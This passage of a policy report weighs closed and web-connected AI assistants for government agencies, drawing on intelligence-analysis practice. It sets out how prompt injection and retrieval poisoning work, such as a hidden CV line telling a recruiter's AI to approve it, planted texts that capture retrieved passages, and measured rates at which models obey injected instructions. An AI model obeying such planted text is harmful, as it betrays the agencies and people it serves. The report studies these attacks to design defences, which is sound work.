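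Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add a document to that employee's mailbox, so outsiders can add material even to a system that most people would call internal because it searches an organisation's own mailboxes and files. The assistant met all three conditions without reading any public web pages. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, makes a related point about Google's rival office assistant, arguing that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

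Government collections contain a lot of text written by outsiders. An asylum file includes the claimant's statements and evidence. A planning department receives objections from residents and reports from developers' consultants, and a procurement team reads bids from competing companies. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's AI system to approve it. A public consultation may be the easiest target, because anyone can respond and the department will probably use software to summarise the responses.

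A collection's size offers limited protection, because the model reads only the few passages that best match the question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false texts for each target question to databases of millions of texts, and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. If the model reads five passages, those texts can fill all five places. The models tested are now old, and the researchers wrote each text for a question they knew in advance. The texts contained false claims rather than commands, but an injected instruction reaches the model by the same route and needs only one place among the retrieved passages.

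An agency can reduce this exposure by labelling each document with its author and keeping the label on every passage when software splits the document. It can then search official guidance separately from submissions and case files. The label also lets the agency apply a rule that David C attributes to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a system processes someone's text, it should have only that person's permissions. A stranger who writes to a department can't open other people's files, so an assistant reading the stranger's letter shouldn't be able to either. Some designs enforce this by having separate parts of the system read the text and take actions.

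### What surveys of live websites have found

Khodayari and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion web addresses, from a public archive collected in October 2025, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. The site's own operator had placed 81% of them. Another 18% were in material that someone else had posted, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments.

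Many of the injections are meant to annoy AI companies. The most common type, found on 2,722 pages in the survey, is an instruction to produce random numbers, probably to spoil data that bots collect without permission. About 1,500 injections are meant to improve or damage somebody's reputation. Most of the injections are invisible to human visitors. Of the pages that had an older copy, about two-thirds already contained an injection a year earlier.

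These figures allow a rough estimate of the danger from injections that don't target anyone in particular. An assistant that read a million random pages would meet about eight with an injection. In the team's tests, all but the smallest models followed plain-text instructions about 3% of the time, so the assistant would read around four million pages before it obeyed one. But search results aren't random, and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an assistant that must rely on obscure pages, as in a data void, is more exposed.

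The survey also undercounts injections, because it would have missed unusual wording, other languages, text inside images, and sites that show AI systems a different page from the one everyone else sees. Its search for known phrases was also bound to find repetitive wording, so its finding that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections needs caution. The team suggests that defences aimed at those templates could achieve a lot. A filter would easily remove much of today's clumsy material, but it would do little against someone who had studied the agency. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

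Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that it had mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages made crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the count, so the increase could be from a very small base. Both surveys left out most social media. They suggest that an agency browsing the ordinary web in early 2026 was unlikely to meet a competent attack by accident. That offers little reassurance to an agency that hostile states have reason to target.

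### How often attacks succeed, and how small rates add up

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. A thousand attempts may cost almost nothing. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises it. Likewise, an attacker who injects instructions into one web page gets a new attempt each time an assistant reads it.

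The table compares this formula with published test results. The first three rows come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and model developers. Gray Swan collected the attacks in public competitions, and the benchmark covers coding, using software tools and controlling a computer screen. The last row comes from a separate test of screen control, reported by VentureBeat. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed specifically against injection, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some.

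| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

The formula predicts too many failures because attempts aren't independent. Attacks succeed repeatedly on some tasks and never on others. In Anthropic's July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 in a web browser, testers made ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments, and 3.7% of the attempts succeeded. If the risk had been the same everywhere, about 31% of the environments would have failed at least once. Only 11 did (8.5%), but in those, more than 40% of the attempts succeeded. An agency should therefore ask which tasks failed, because its own work may resemble one of them.

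The browser test also shows rapid improvement. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed in 31.5% of attempts. Anthropic's strongest safeguards check both incoming text and outgoing actions. With them on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 2%. General ability didn't guarantee resistance. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.9%.

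Companies are harder to compare. In the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish, and all the companies have since released newer models. The numbers also change with the test. In July, Anthropic reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and the same model's rate was 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks.

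Other companies had published much less than Anthropic about injection rates. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had reported rates for four kinds of use. OpenAI had reported them for one, connections to outside services under known attacks, and Google had reported none for its Gemini 3 models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

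Fixed tests can also overstate how well a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published ones. Anthropic's adaptive tests can understate a defence, because they give the attacker many tries at a known set of tasks, which real attackers rarely get. A public chatbot comes closer to those conditions than an internal tool does, since anyone can practise on it.

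In one of these tests, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 during coding tasks succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, far more often than its benchmark score would suggest. A separate safeguard against hacking had redirected 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself. Because the model named in a contract may not be the one that reads a retrieved page, an agency should test the whole service as its staff will use it.

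None of these benchmarks measures an assistant that only searches and writes an answer. The summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues comes closest. In that test, commercial models of undisclosed size followed 0.6% of the injections, but those were ordinary injections from the web that weren't tailored to the models.

### What the security agencies advise

The joint guidance from the five countries names web search as a route for injection. It advises organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would exclude many of the uses that most interest governments. The guidance is about agents that plan and act with little supervision, which clearly includes an assistant that chooses its own searches, opens case files and drafts letters, but largely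 excludes one that answers a single question from published pages.

The US National Security Agency co-wrote the guidance, yet the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform handles controlled information and connects to Google Search. The platform may keep controlled information separate from web search, so this doesn't prove a breach. An auditor would need to establish whether the model can read a controlled document and then send a query to the web in the same conversation.

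David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting the damage with ordinary software rules that the model can't override. For example, the software could block a benefits assistant from emailing anyone except the claimant whose file is open, whatever the model writes. Such a rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Products that filter incoming text are still useful, but David C tells buyers to beware of any that promise to "stop" prompt injection. Willison says that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is a failing grade in web security.

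Agencies should also log what the model received, what it wrote and which tools it tried to use. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of refused or failed actions may reveal an attack before it works. In a closed collection, staff can also use the log to find the document that contained the instruction, remove it and look for others from the same sender. This is much harder with a web page, because its owner may already have changed it.

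David C suggests that if an agency can't tolerate the risk that remains, the task may not suit a language model at all. An agency might reasonably decide this about a system that reads letters from the public, holds the addresses of protected witnesses and can send messages without approval. It could still use a model to summarise the letters if the model had no access to the addresses and a person sent the replies.

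## What does intelligence analysis teach about secret and open sources?

Intelligence agencies had to decide which text to trust long before language models existed. Some of their material comes from agents, intercepted messages and spy satellites, and only people with a security clearance can read it. The rest comes from newspapers, company registers and websites that anyone can read. Both kinds of source contain falsehoods, and a case in which false information came from a secret source strongly influenced the American rules for handling them.

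### How a secret source misled Washington

An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the German service controlled him and the CIA never had access to him. The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other US agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

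The agencies grew more certain as the reports arrived. In December 2000 they cautioned that they couldn't confirm Iraq had produced biological agents. Their joint estimate of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, cited Curveball's account at the UN Security Council in February 2003, a month before the invasion. Investigators later found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that officials had ignored several warnings about him and punished colleagues who had proof that he lied. Officials did not admit the error until May 2004.

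Curveball's story was false, and secrecy kept away people who might have tested it. The Germans told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. The DIA did not try to validate his reporting. The commission that investigated the affair called this "a major failure in operational tradecraft", in findings that Drumheller and Monaghan reproduce.

The agencies also thought that three other people had confirmed the story. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again that July. Like the analyst's note about the school in Minab, the warning wasn't attached to the record that people used.

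An outsider can sometimes find a fault quickly. In a related case, the United States obtained documents in October 2002 about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and the CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Curveball's claims would have been harder to disprove because they concerned trucks in Iraq, which nobody could check as easily as a date, but specialists who questioned him directly might have discovered that he was lying.

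### What analysts have to write down

According to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require regular evaluation of how agencies reach and express their judgements. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, first issued in 2007. The current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

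ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, what access the source had, what might have motivated the source and whether someone might be trying to deceive them. They must also separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. For example, a harbour clerk might report that twelve armoured vehicles came off a ship last night. The clerk's statement is evidence. If nobody has reported that the vehicles are for the army, and not for resale abroad, an analyst who believes this is making an assumption. The analyst might then judge that the army will probably use them near the border within a month, but that judgement fails if the assumption is wrong. The directive asks analysts to explain how their judgements depend on their assumptions and to consider other explanations.

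Words for likelihood have fixed ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. An analyst might estimate a 70% chance of a border deployment from one clerk's report or from years of watching the army, and would have much more confidence in the second estimate. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. But the National Intelligence University found that agencies struggled to apply the guidance because the directive never defined the confidence levels. Two agencies could both write "moderate confidence" and mean different things.

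ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite a source whenever a particular judgement depends on it. They should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. The directive also strongly encourages a short statement on the sources as a whole, covering which ones matter most and which agree or conflict. If a source can change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. In an emergency, analysts can issue a product first and add the sources within 30 days.

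Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024, tells analysts how to cite a social media post or a chatbot, which neither directive did. Federal News Network reports that it replaced an unpublished version from 2017 and is part of an effort to make open sources a "first resort" for analysts. Pangea Research, which publishes guides for intelligence practitioners, explains that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. The model version, the prompt and the settings can all change the result. If a commercial database repackages someone else's data, the citation should also name who created or owns the original and describe any changes.

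Pangea Research interprets the standard as treating AI tools as sources, with training data as the equivalent of a human source's access. That comparison works for an answer from a model's memory, but less well for retrieval. If an assistant summarises five newspaper articles, the articles are the sources and the assistant has processed them. Readers need the analyst to cite both, so they know where the claims came from and that the assistant may have misread the articles.

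### Grading the source and the report separately

Many Western agencies grade raw reports with the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. A letter describes the source's reliability and a number describes the credibility of this particular piece of information. *Admiralty Scale*, a version written for use in software, lists the grades:

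| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Most of the harbour clerk's reports over the past three years were right, so the clerk is rated B. The delivery fits earlier reports that the army had ordered vehicles of this type, but nobody has independently confirmed the delivery, so the information is rated 2. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* says an analyst who sees B2 knows all this "before reading a word".

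If a satellite image then shows twelve vehicles on the quay, the grade becomes B1. The letter stays the same because the clerk's record hasn't changed much. If the image shows an empty quay and no sign that anyone has moved anything, the report might drop to B4 or B5. The two-part grade can record a reliable person's mistake without lowering the clerk's reliability rating. It can also record that other evidence confirms a known liar's claim.

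According to *Intelligence source and information reliability*, which reproduces the US Army's wording, an E source has a history of invalid information, while an F source may or may not be reliable. An F is therefore not a worse rating than an E. A stranger who posts about the same ship online would be rated F, as would most websites that an AI system comes across for the first time.

In practice, people find it hard to keep the two scales apart. Graders mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they judge a report's credibility by its source. Readers have trouble too. In 1975, Samet asked US Army captains to compare reports by their grades and, in a separate task, to assign each grade a probability. In about a third of cases, the answers to the two tasks conflicted or didn't settle which report was better. The grades record useful distinctions, but an agency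 shouldn't treat them as measurements.

### Why two reports may count as one

Pages that repeated Germain's invented hot-dog contest made one source look like several, which intelligence analysts call circular reporting. Reports can also be partly independent, so an analyst has to weigh the second in the light of the first. If H is the claim and R1 and R2 are two reports of it, the odds that H is true should be multiplied by:

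[P(R1 | H) / P(R1 | not H)] × [P(R2 | R1, H) / P(R2 | R1, not H)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much more likely the first report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The right-hand bracket measures the same for the second report, given that the first exists.

Before the clerk wrote, an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that the vehicles had arrived, or odds of 1 to 4. The clerk is three times as likely to report a delivery if it happened as if it didn't, so the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If a coastguard officer who saw the ship independently of the clerk sends an equally reliable report, the odds triple again to 9 to 4, or 69%.

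But the second report may be a newspaper article whose author spoke only to the clerk. The newspaper would have printed the clerk's story whether or not it was true, so the right-hand bracket equals 1 and the chance stays at 43%. Two reports with the same origin should change a judgement no more than one does, unless somebody checked the claim before repeating it. If the newspaper made a few calls, and so prints 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones, its article multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chance then rises to 53%, compared with 69% if the second report came from a separate witness.

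Curveball supplied new details over time, but all his reports depended on whether he was telling the truth. If an analyst had treated each of 100 reports as independent evidence that raised the odds by only 10%, the odds would have grown almost 14,000-fold (1.1^100), and a 20% chance would have become more than 99.9%. Nobody did this calculation, but reading many reports from one man can inflate a reader's confidence in the same way.

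Secrecy makes circular reporting harder to detect. Agencies hide the names of their sources to protect them, so two reports from different agencies may describe the same source in different words and look independent. An AI system can add to the problem, because its summary of a report may go into the same collection and later turn up in a search as a second document. ICD 206's preference for the most original source is a good defence against both problems if someone can trace the claim back to it.

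### Do people overrate secrets?

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether people treat secrecy itself as a sign of quality. In the first of three experiments, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the other two, participants rated government documents as higher quality when the documents were labeled secret.

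The researchers describe the document test in more detail in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. Both papers were already public, so the researchers could present the same text as either secret or public. People also considered a national security decision wiser when they thought it was based on secret information.

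Giving secret information more weight is partly reasonable. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog on intelligence analysis, notes in its summary of the research that secret information is sometimes better. An intercepted order to move troops, for example, is better evidence than a columnist's guess about them. The mistake is to read a document and then rate it more highly because it is labeled secret. The results may also not apply fully to trained analysts, who see enough dull or wrong classified papers to be less impressed by the label.

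An official link in a chatbot's answer may have a similar effect on the public, though these experiments did not test that. The risk is more direct in a system that searches classified files, because a ranking rule that always put classified documents above open ones would apply the same bias to every question. An analyst reading the top few passages might never see the newspaper article that contradicted them.

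### Forecasters without clearances

If secret information gave analysts a large advantage, they would predict world events better than people who only read the news. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in a government-funded project had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Many people have since cited this as proof that talented amateurs forecast better than the CIA.

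Seth Goldstein and his colleagues published the main evidence. They compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a university-led team that recruited thousands of volunteers, with those from a prediction market for analysts with security clearances, where the analysts bet on events and the price is used as the probability. Goldstein managed the project for the intelligence agencies' research funder. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014.

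The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. The volunteers' best method scored 0.15, and the analysts' market scored 0.23.

The comparison, however, changed both who made the forecasts and how they were combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the volunteers also had a prediction market, which performed about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The winning method gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1.

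That last step can make a large difference. A common formula is:

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

If the crowd's combined forecast p is 70% and a is 2, p′ is about 84%. When the event occurs, the score improves from 0.09 to 0.02, even though nobody has learned anything new. The adjustment is based on the idea that a crowd tends to be too cautious because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. If the crowd is already too confident, the adjustment makes the forecast worse. Nobody applied such a method to the analysts' individual forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would have remained.

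Aggregation may not explain all of it. The following year, the project's best forecasters, called superforecasters, had their own market, which Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report did about as well as the winning method. This suggests that choosing good people also matters. But that later comparison did not include the analysts' market, and the winning pool in Goldstein's study mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. In a discussion of the review, Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for governments, added that prediction markets are poorly suited to classified settings because few people can take part. Specialists may also have been betting on subjects outside their field.

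Researchers also dispute whether analysts' written reports predict events as well as the analysts' prediction market did. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had five other analysts read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. The market was significantly more accurate, and reading the reports did not, on average, improve the readers' own forecasts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes the conclusion because readers whose own forecasts were good also extracted good forecasts from the reports (a correlation of 0.98, though with only five readers). The results may therefore reflect the readers' skill as much as the quality of the reports. The test also shows why fixed probability ranges for words like "likely" are useful.

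The studies were limited to questions with publicly checkable answers, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, because outsiders had to be able to take part. The press usually covers such events well. Classified access probably matters more for questions that newspapers can't answer, such as where a particular missile is tonight, so the studies don't establish that secrets are worthless. But the evidence does undermine the assumption that a closed system must give better answers because its documents are classified. Intelligence agencies have been slow to act on the research. They sponsored two crowd-forecasting platforms between 2010 and 2020 but struggled to bring the results into their regular products (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

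### AI on both sides of the divide

US intelligence agencies now have AI systems for both open and secret material. Osiris, an assistant developed by the CIA, works with unclassified public and commercial data. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using it to get annotated summaries and ask follow-up questions. For secret work, Microsoft said that year that it had installed a version of GPT-4 on a government cloud with no internet connection, where it could read files without learning from them.

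In 2024 the intelligence agencies acknowledged that they needed new methods and training to deal with false information from generative AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). ODNI's AI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, took effect in January 2025 and makes a chief data officer responsible for how agencies manage data throughout an AI system's life. *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models* addresses a privacy problem that isolating a model doesn't solve. Commercial models have already absorbed personal information about Americans in training, and an agency may then add more from its own collection. The Pentagon went further in mixing closed and open sources when it connected GenAI.mil, which handles controlled information, to Google Search.

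Keeping the systems apart protects secrets, but it leaves each assistant with only part of the evidence. An assistant limited to open sources can't check a newspaper report against an intercepted message that contradicts it, and one on an isolated network has no access to this morning's news unless someone has copied it in. ICD 203 calls for analysis that draws on all relevant information, so a person has to combine the evidence from both systems.

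Agencies usually solve part of this by copying open material onto the secret network, which is much safer than moving anything the other way. Each copy needs a record of its origin and date. Otherwise, a blog post in a classified database can look like any other record there, and a classified report based on that post can look like independent confirmation of it.

### What a search gives away

Even when web search returns good results, the query can also reveal what an agency is working on, as Microsoft's Fabrikam example showed. In intelligence work, the person who learns of the query may be the target.

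An investigator might suspect that a small shipping company is smuggling valves for a weapons programme. If an assistant searches for the company's name, the type of valve and a harbour official's name together, that single query reveals the whole theory to the search provider. Splitting the search into three queries helps only a little, because the provider can see that they came from the same account within a minute of each other. Encryption hides the queries from anyone watching the connection, but the provider still has to read them.

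Opening a web page also gives its owner information, because the site's records normally show when each visitor came and from what network address. If the shipping company's page about one warehouse gets two visits a month and then eight in an afternoon, the owner has reason to move the valves. A suspicious owner could even set a trap by inventing a subsidiary and mentioning it only in a document that might leak. Any visit to the subsidiary's page would then show that someone had read the document.

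An AI agent can make this exposure worse. It may send many queries in quick succession, and it may include a distinctive name from a secret file to get the best results, when the analyst might have known to leave that name out.

An agency can hide its network address from a website's owner, but a search provider can still read its queries. It can also send decoy queries, but real queries tend to form a consistent pattern that random ones lack. As with maps of military targets, it is safer to download a whole company register and search it internally, although the copy will be somewhat out of date.

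For questions that need live results, the software can turn off web search in any conversation that has included secret material, or require a person to approve each query before it is sent. Approval works for a few sensitive searches a day, but someone who has to approve hundreds will probably stop reading them.

### Where the comparison with retrieval fails

Much of this practice applies directly to a retrieval system. Like a raw report, a retrieved passage needs an origin and a date, and the publisher's track record is separate from the evidence for the claim. Five passages may all have the same origin, and a document's presence in a closed collection doesn't make it true. Software could attach grades to passages before a model reads them.

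But an analyst can question the source, which a retrieval system normally can't do. An officer who meets the harbour clerk can ask whether he saw the vehicles himself, how he counted them in the dark and who else was on the quay. The officer can also test him with a question the agency already knows the answer to. A system that only reads documents is in the same position as the Americans were with Curveball, when they had a stack of written claims but couldn't speak to the man who made them.

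Analysts also remember how reliable their sources have been. Someone who has worked on a country for ten years knows that a particular clerk exaggerated in March and that a certain newspaper belongs to the president's cousin. A language model may have picked up a well-known outlet's reputation in training, but it doesn't normally keep a record of which pages gave it false information last week. Developers can store such a record outside the model, but filling it is harder because someone has to find out which claims were true and report back. A benefits agency could use successful appeals for this, while the developers of a general web assistant would seldom find out that an answer was wrong.

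An agency can keep a file on several hundred human sources, but a web search may reach millions of sites, many of them new or anonymous. Most would get an F (reliability cannot be judged), which is little help to the model. Grading whole domains would reduce the work but hide differences within them, since a newspaper's court reports and its readers' comments can share a domain. Dishonest publishers are also harder to deter because they can open another site, whereas an agent caught lying may lose his pay and his contact.

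Software can compare all 100 reports from one source in minutes and list every date or quantity that changed between them. It can also check each date against a calendar, which would have caught the Niger forgery. It can't arrange a meeting with the source, so an agency should have it send the contradictions to someone who can.

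## What designs lie between fully closed and fully open?

Intelligence agencies keep secret files on separate networks and copy selected open material onto them. Other public bodies can also mix the two approaches. The first five designs below are ordered roughly from most closed to most open, by how much text from strangers can reach the model. An agency can add either of two further methods to any of these designs to limit the damage when the model reads a bad page.

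### Live connections to official registers

In this design, the model queries a government's own database when a question arrives, so it doesn't rely on a copy that could go out of date. The link is often built with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. GovInfo, the US government's online collection of federal publications, announced a public preview of such a connection on 22 January 2026. According to the Government Publishing Office's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the preview offers basic search and retrieval over the same data as the public website. Any model that sends the same request gets the same response, which web search doesn't guarantee. The results still depend on whether the model uses the connection and how well it words the request.

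Britain has similar projects. *Model Context Protocol Setup* explains how to connect AI assistants to Lex, a government service for researching UK law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published a record of Parlex, which searches by meaning across parliamentary debates, legislation, case law and parliamentary questions.

A live connection to the register mainly reduces staleness, and *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) presents such connections as a way to keep answers current. Contamination and prompt injection also become less likely, because strangers can't publish in the register. Both remain possible, since even an accurate record of debates will include a politician's wrong statistic. Coverage gaps remain, because a register of laws doesn't include instructions for filling in a claim form. Curator bias remains too. If the register included the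 CDC's website, a live connection would have delivered the rewritten vaccine page as soon as it appeared.

An agency can also keep live data away from the model. In the Romanian support assistant, Mușetoiu used fixed rules to catch requests for live data, such as "what is the fiscal code of beneficiary X?", before they reached the model. The software replies that the assistant has no access to live data and offers a read-only database query for an employee to run. This prevents the model from presenting a value in an old support ticket as current.

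### Stored copies of selected web pages

An agency can choose useful pages from other organisations, copy them into its own collection and refresh them on a schedule. For example, a benefits department could copy the Scottish government's pages on carers to answer the carer who moved to Glasgow. GOV.UK Chat's index works in much the same way, except that it copies the government's own pages and the publishing system notifies it when a page changes. Other organisations' websites usually don't send such notifications.

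Suppose a page changes once a year, on an unpredictable date, and the software refreshes its copy at fixed intervals. The copy will be out of date for half an interval each year on average. That is 15 days, or about 4% of the year, with a refresh every 30 days, and half a day, or about 0.1%, with a daily refresh. Benefit rates usually change on a date known in advance, so the agency can schedule an extra refresh for that morning.

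Nobody can plant a new page in a stored collection of chosen web pages, and questions don't leave the agency's network to reach a search engine. But a page's owner can still change it, and so can someone who breaks into the site. The software can compare each new copy with the previous one and hold back large changes until a person reviews them. The first copy needs the closest check, since comparison can't reveal an injection that was there from the start.

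### Web material on an isolated network

An intelligence agency that wants web material without letting anything out can download pages on a machine connected to the internet and send them to its isolated network through a data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. In a common type, one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. The receiving side can't report a lost file, so the sender normally adds redundant data or sends files more than once.

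This protects queries better than any other design here, because an analyst's searches stay inside. It also removes one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, so an injected instruction might still distort an answer but couldn't send a secret file out over the network. Contamination and staleness remain, so every page still needs a label showing its origin and date.

The downloads can still reveal the agency's interests if it fetches a company's page soon after a secret report mentions the company. Copying whole sites on a fixed schedule reveals much less, but the agency has to store and check more material. An analyst who needs a page outside the regular copy has to request it from the connected side, and each request reveals a little about what the agency is looking for.

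### An allowlist that the search tool enforces

Agencies that need current pages from many sites, but don't want the whole web, can use an allowlist, a list of the only domains the system may search or read. A list in the prompt had little effect in the Icelandic test, but if the software enforces the list, every citation should come from a listed domain. Canada's AI Answers takes this general approach, searching and downloading only federal government websites.

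The software has to filter the search results against the list and check each address again before opening it, because an approved page may link or redirect to a site that isn't on the list.

A whole domain can also be too broad a unit to approve or exclude. Vísir is a mainstream Icelandic news site that 61% of survey respondents considered politically independent, yet reviewers in the study by Einarsson and colleagues flagged it eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A list that approves the news section and leaves out the opinion section would keep the newsroom's reporting.

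An enforced list of approved sites greatly reduces contamination and makes it harder to plant an injection, although attackers can still use comments and contributed articles on those sites. Queries still go to the search provider. The list also introduces the curator bias and coverage gaps of a closed collection. The agency should log the questions that no listed site answered and use them to decide what to add.

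### The closed collection first, the web second

An assistant can also search its closed collection first and turn to the web only when it would otherwise abstain. It should then tell the user that it has used the web. The carer in Glasgow might read: "Our guidance doesn't cover Scotland. This answer comes from mygov.scot, which we have not checked."

Detecting when the collection has failed is the difficult part. The Icelandic results allow a rough estimate for an assistant that searches the web whenever its closed answer contains the stock sentence about insufficient material. That sentence appeared in 70% of closed answers and in 87% of those that failed to address the question. Out of 100 questions, the closed mode would fail on about 51. The assistant would send about 45 of these to the web, and the user would get a failed answer to the other 6 or 7. It would also send about 25 questions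 that the closed mode had already answered adequately. If reviewers still objected to a source in 35% of web answers, about 25 of the 100 answers would have a flagged web source, compared with 35 if every answer came from the web.

That is a modest improvement, largely because the archive is old. GOV.UK Chat leaves only 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, so a similar fallback there would use the web much less often. It would also help if the model returned a separate label, such as "full", "partial" or "none", so that the software didn't have to look for a stock phrase.

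Mușetoiu used the similarity between a new request and past tickets to decide how to handle it. Routine requests get a template, most others get an ordinary retrieved answer, and harder ones go to a larger model. The last step is to refer the request to a person rather than search the web. The similarity score requires no extra computation because the search has already calculated it, but a high score doesn't mean that the matching record is current.

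Staleness is the main weakness of this design, because an assistant that finds an outdated article never reaches the web page that would have corrected it. Treating expired records as missing would solve part of the problem. Web answers also need more care than usual, since a question that official guidance doesn't cover may fall into a data void on the web as well. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a second model assess each cited page against explicit criteria before the user sees the answer. They haven't tested this, and it would add another model call to each answer.

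### Answering from each source separately

When a model reads ten pages together, one of them can corrupt the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question from each page alone, and software then combines the answers. A false statement or an injected instruction can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own page.

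The simplest way to combine answers from different pages is a vote. Suppose a search for the Carer's Allowance earnings limit returns ten pages, two of them planted. Of the eight genuine pages, six give the correct £204, one gives last year's £196 and one gives no figure. Both planted pages give an invented £240. The correct figure wins with six votes, against two for £240 and one for £196.

An attacker would do better to support the honest runner-up, but two extra votes for £196 would bring it only to three. In general, if the leading answer has a votes from honest pages, the runner-up has b and there are m planted pages, the attacker can't change the winner as long as:

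a − b > m

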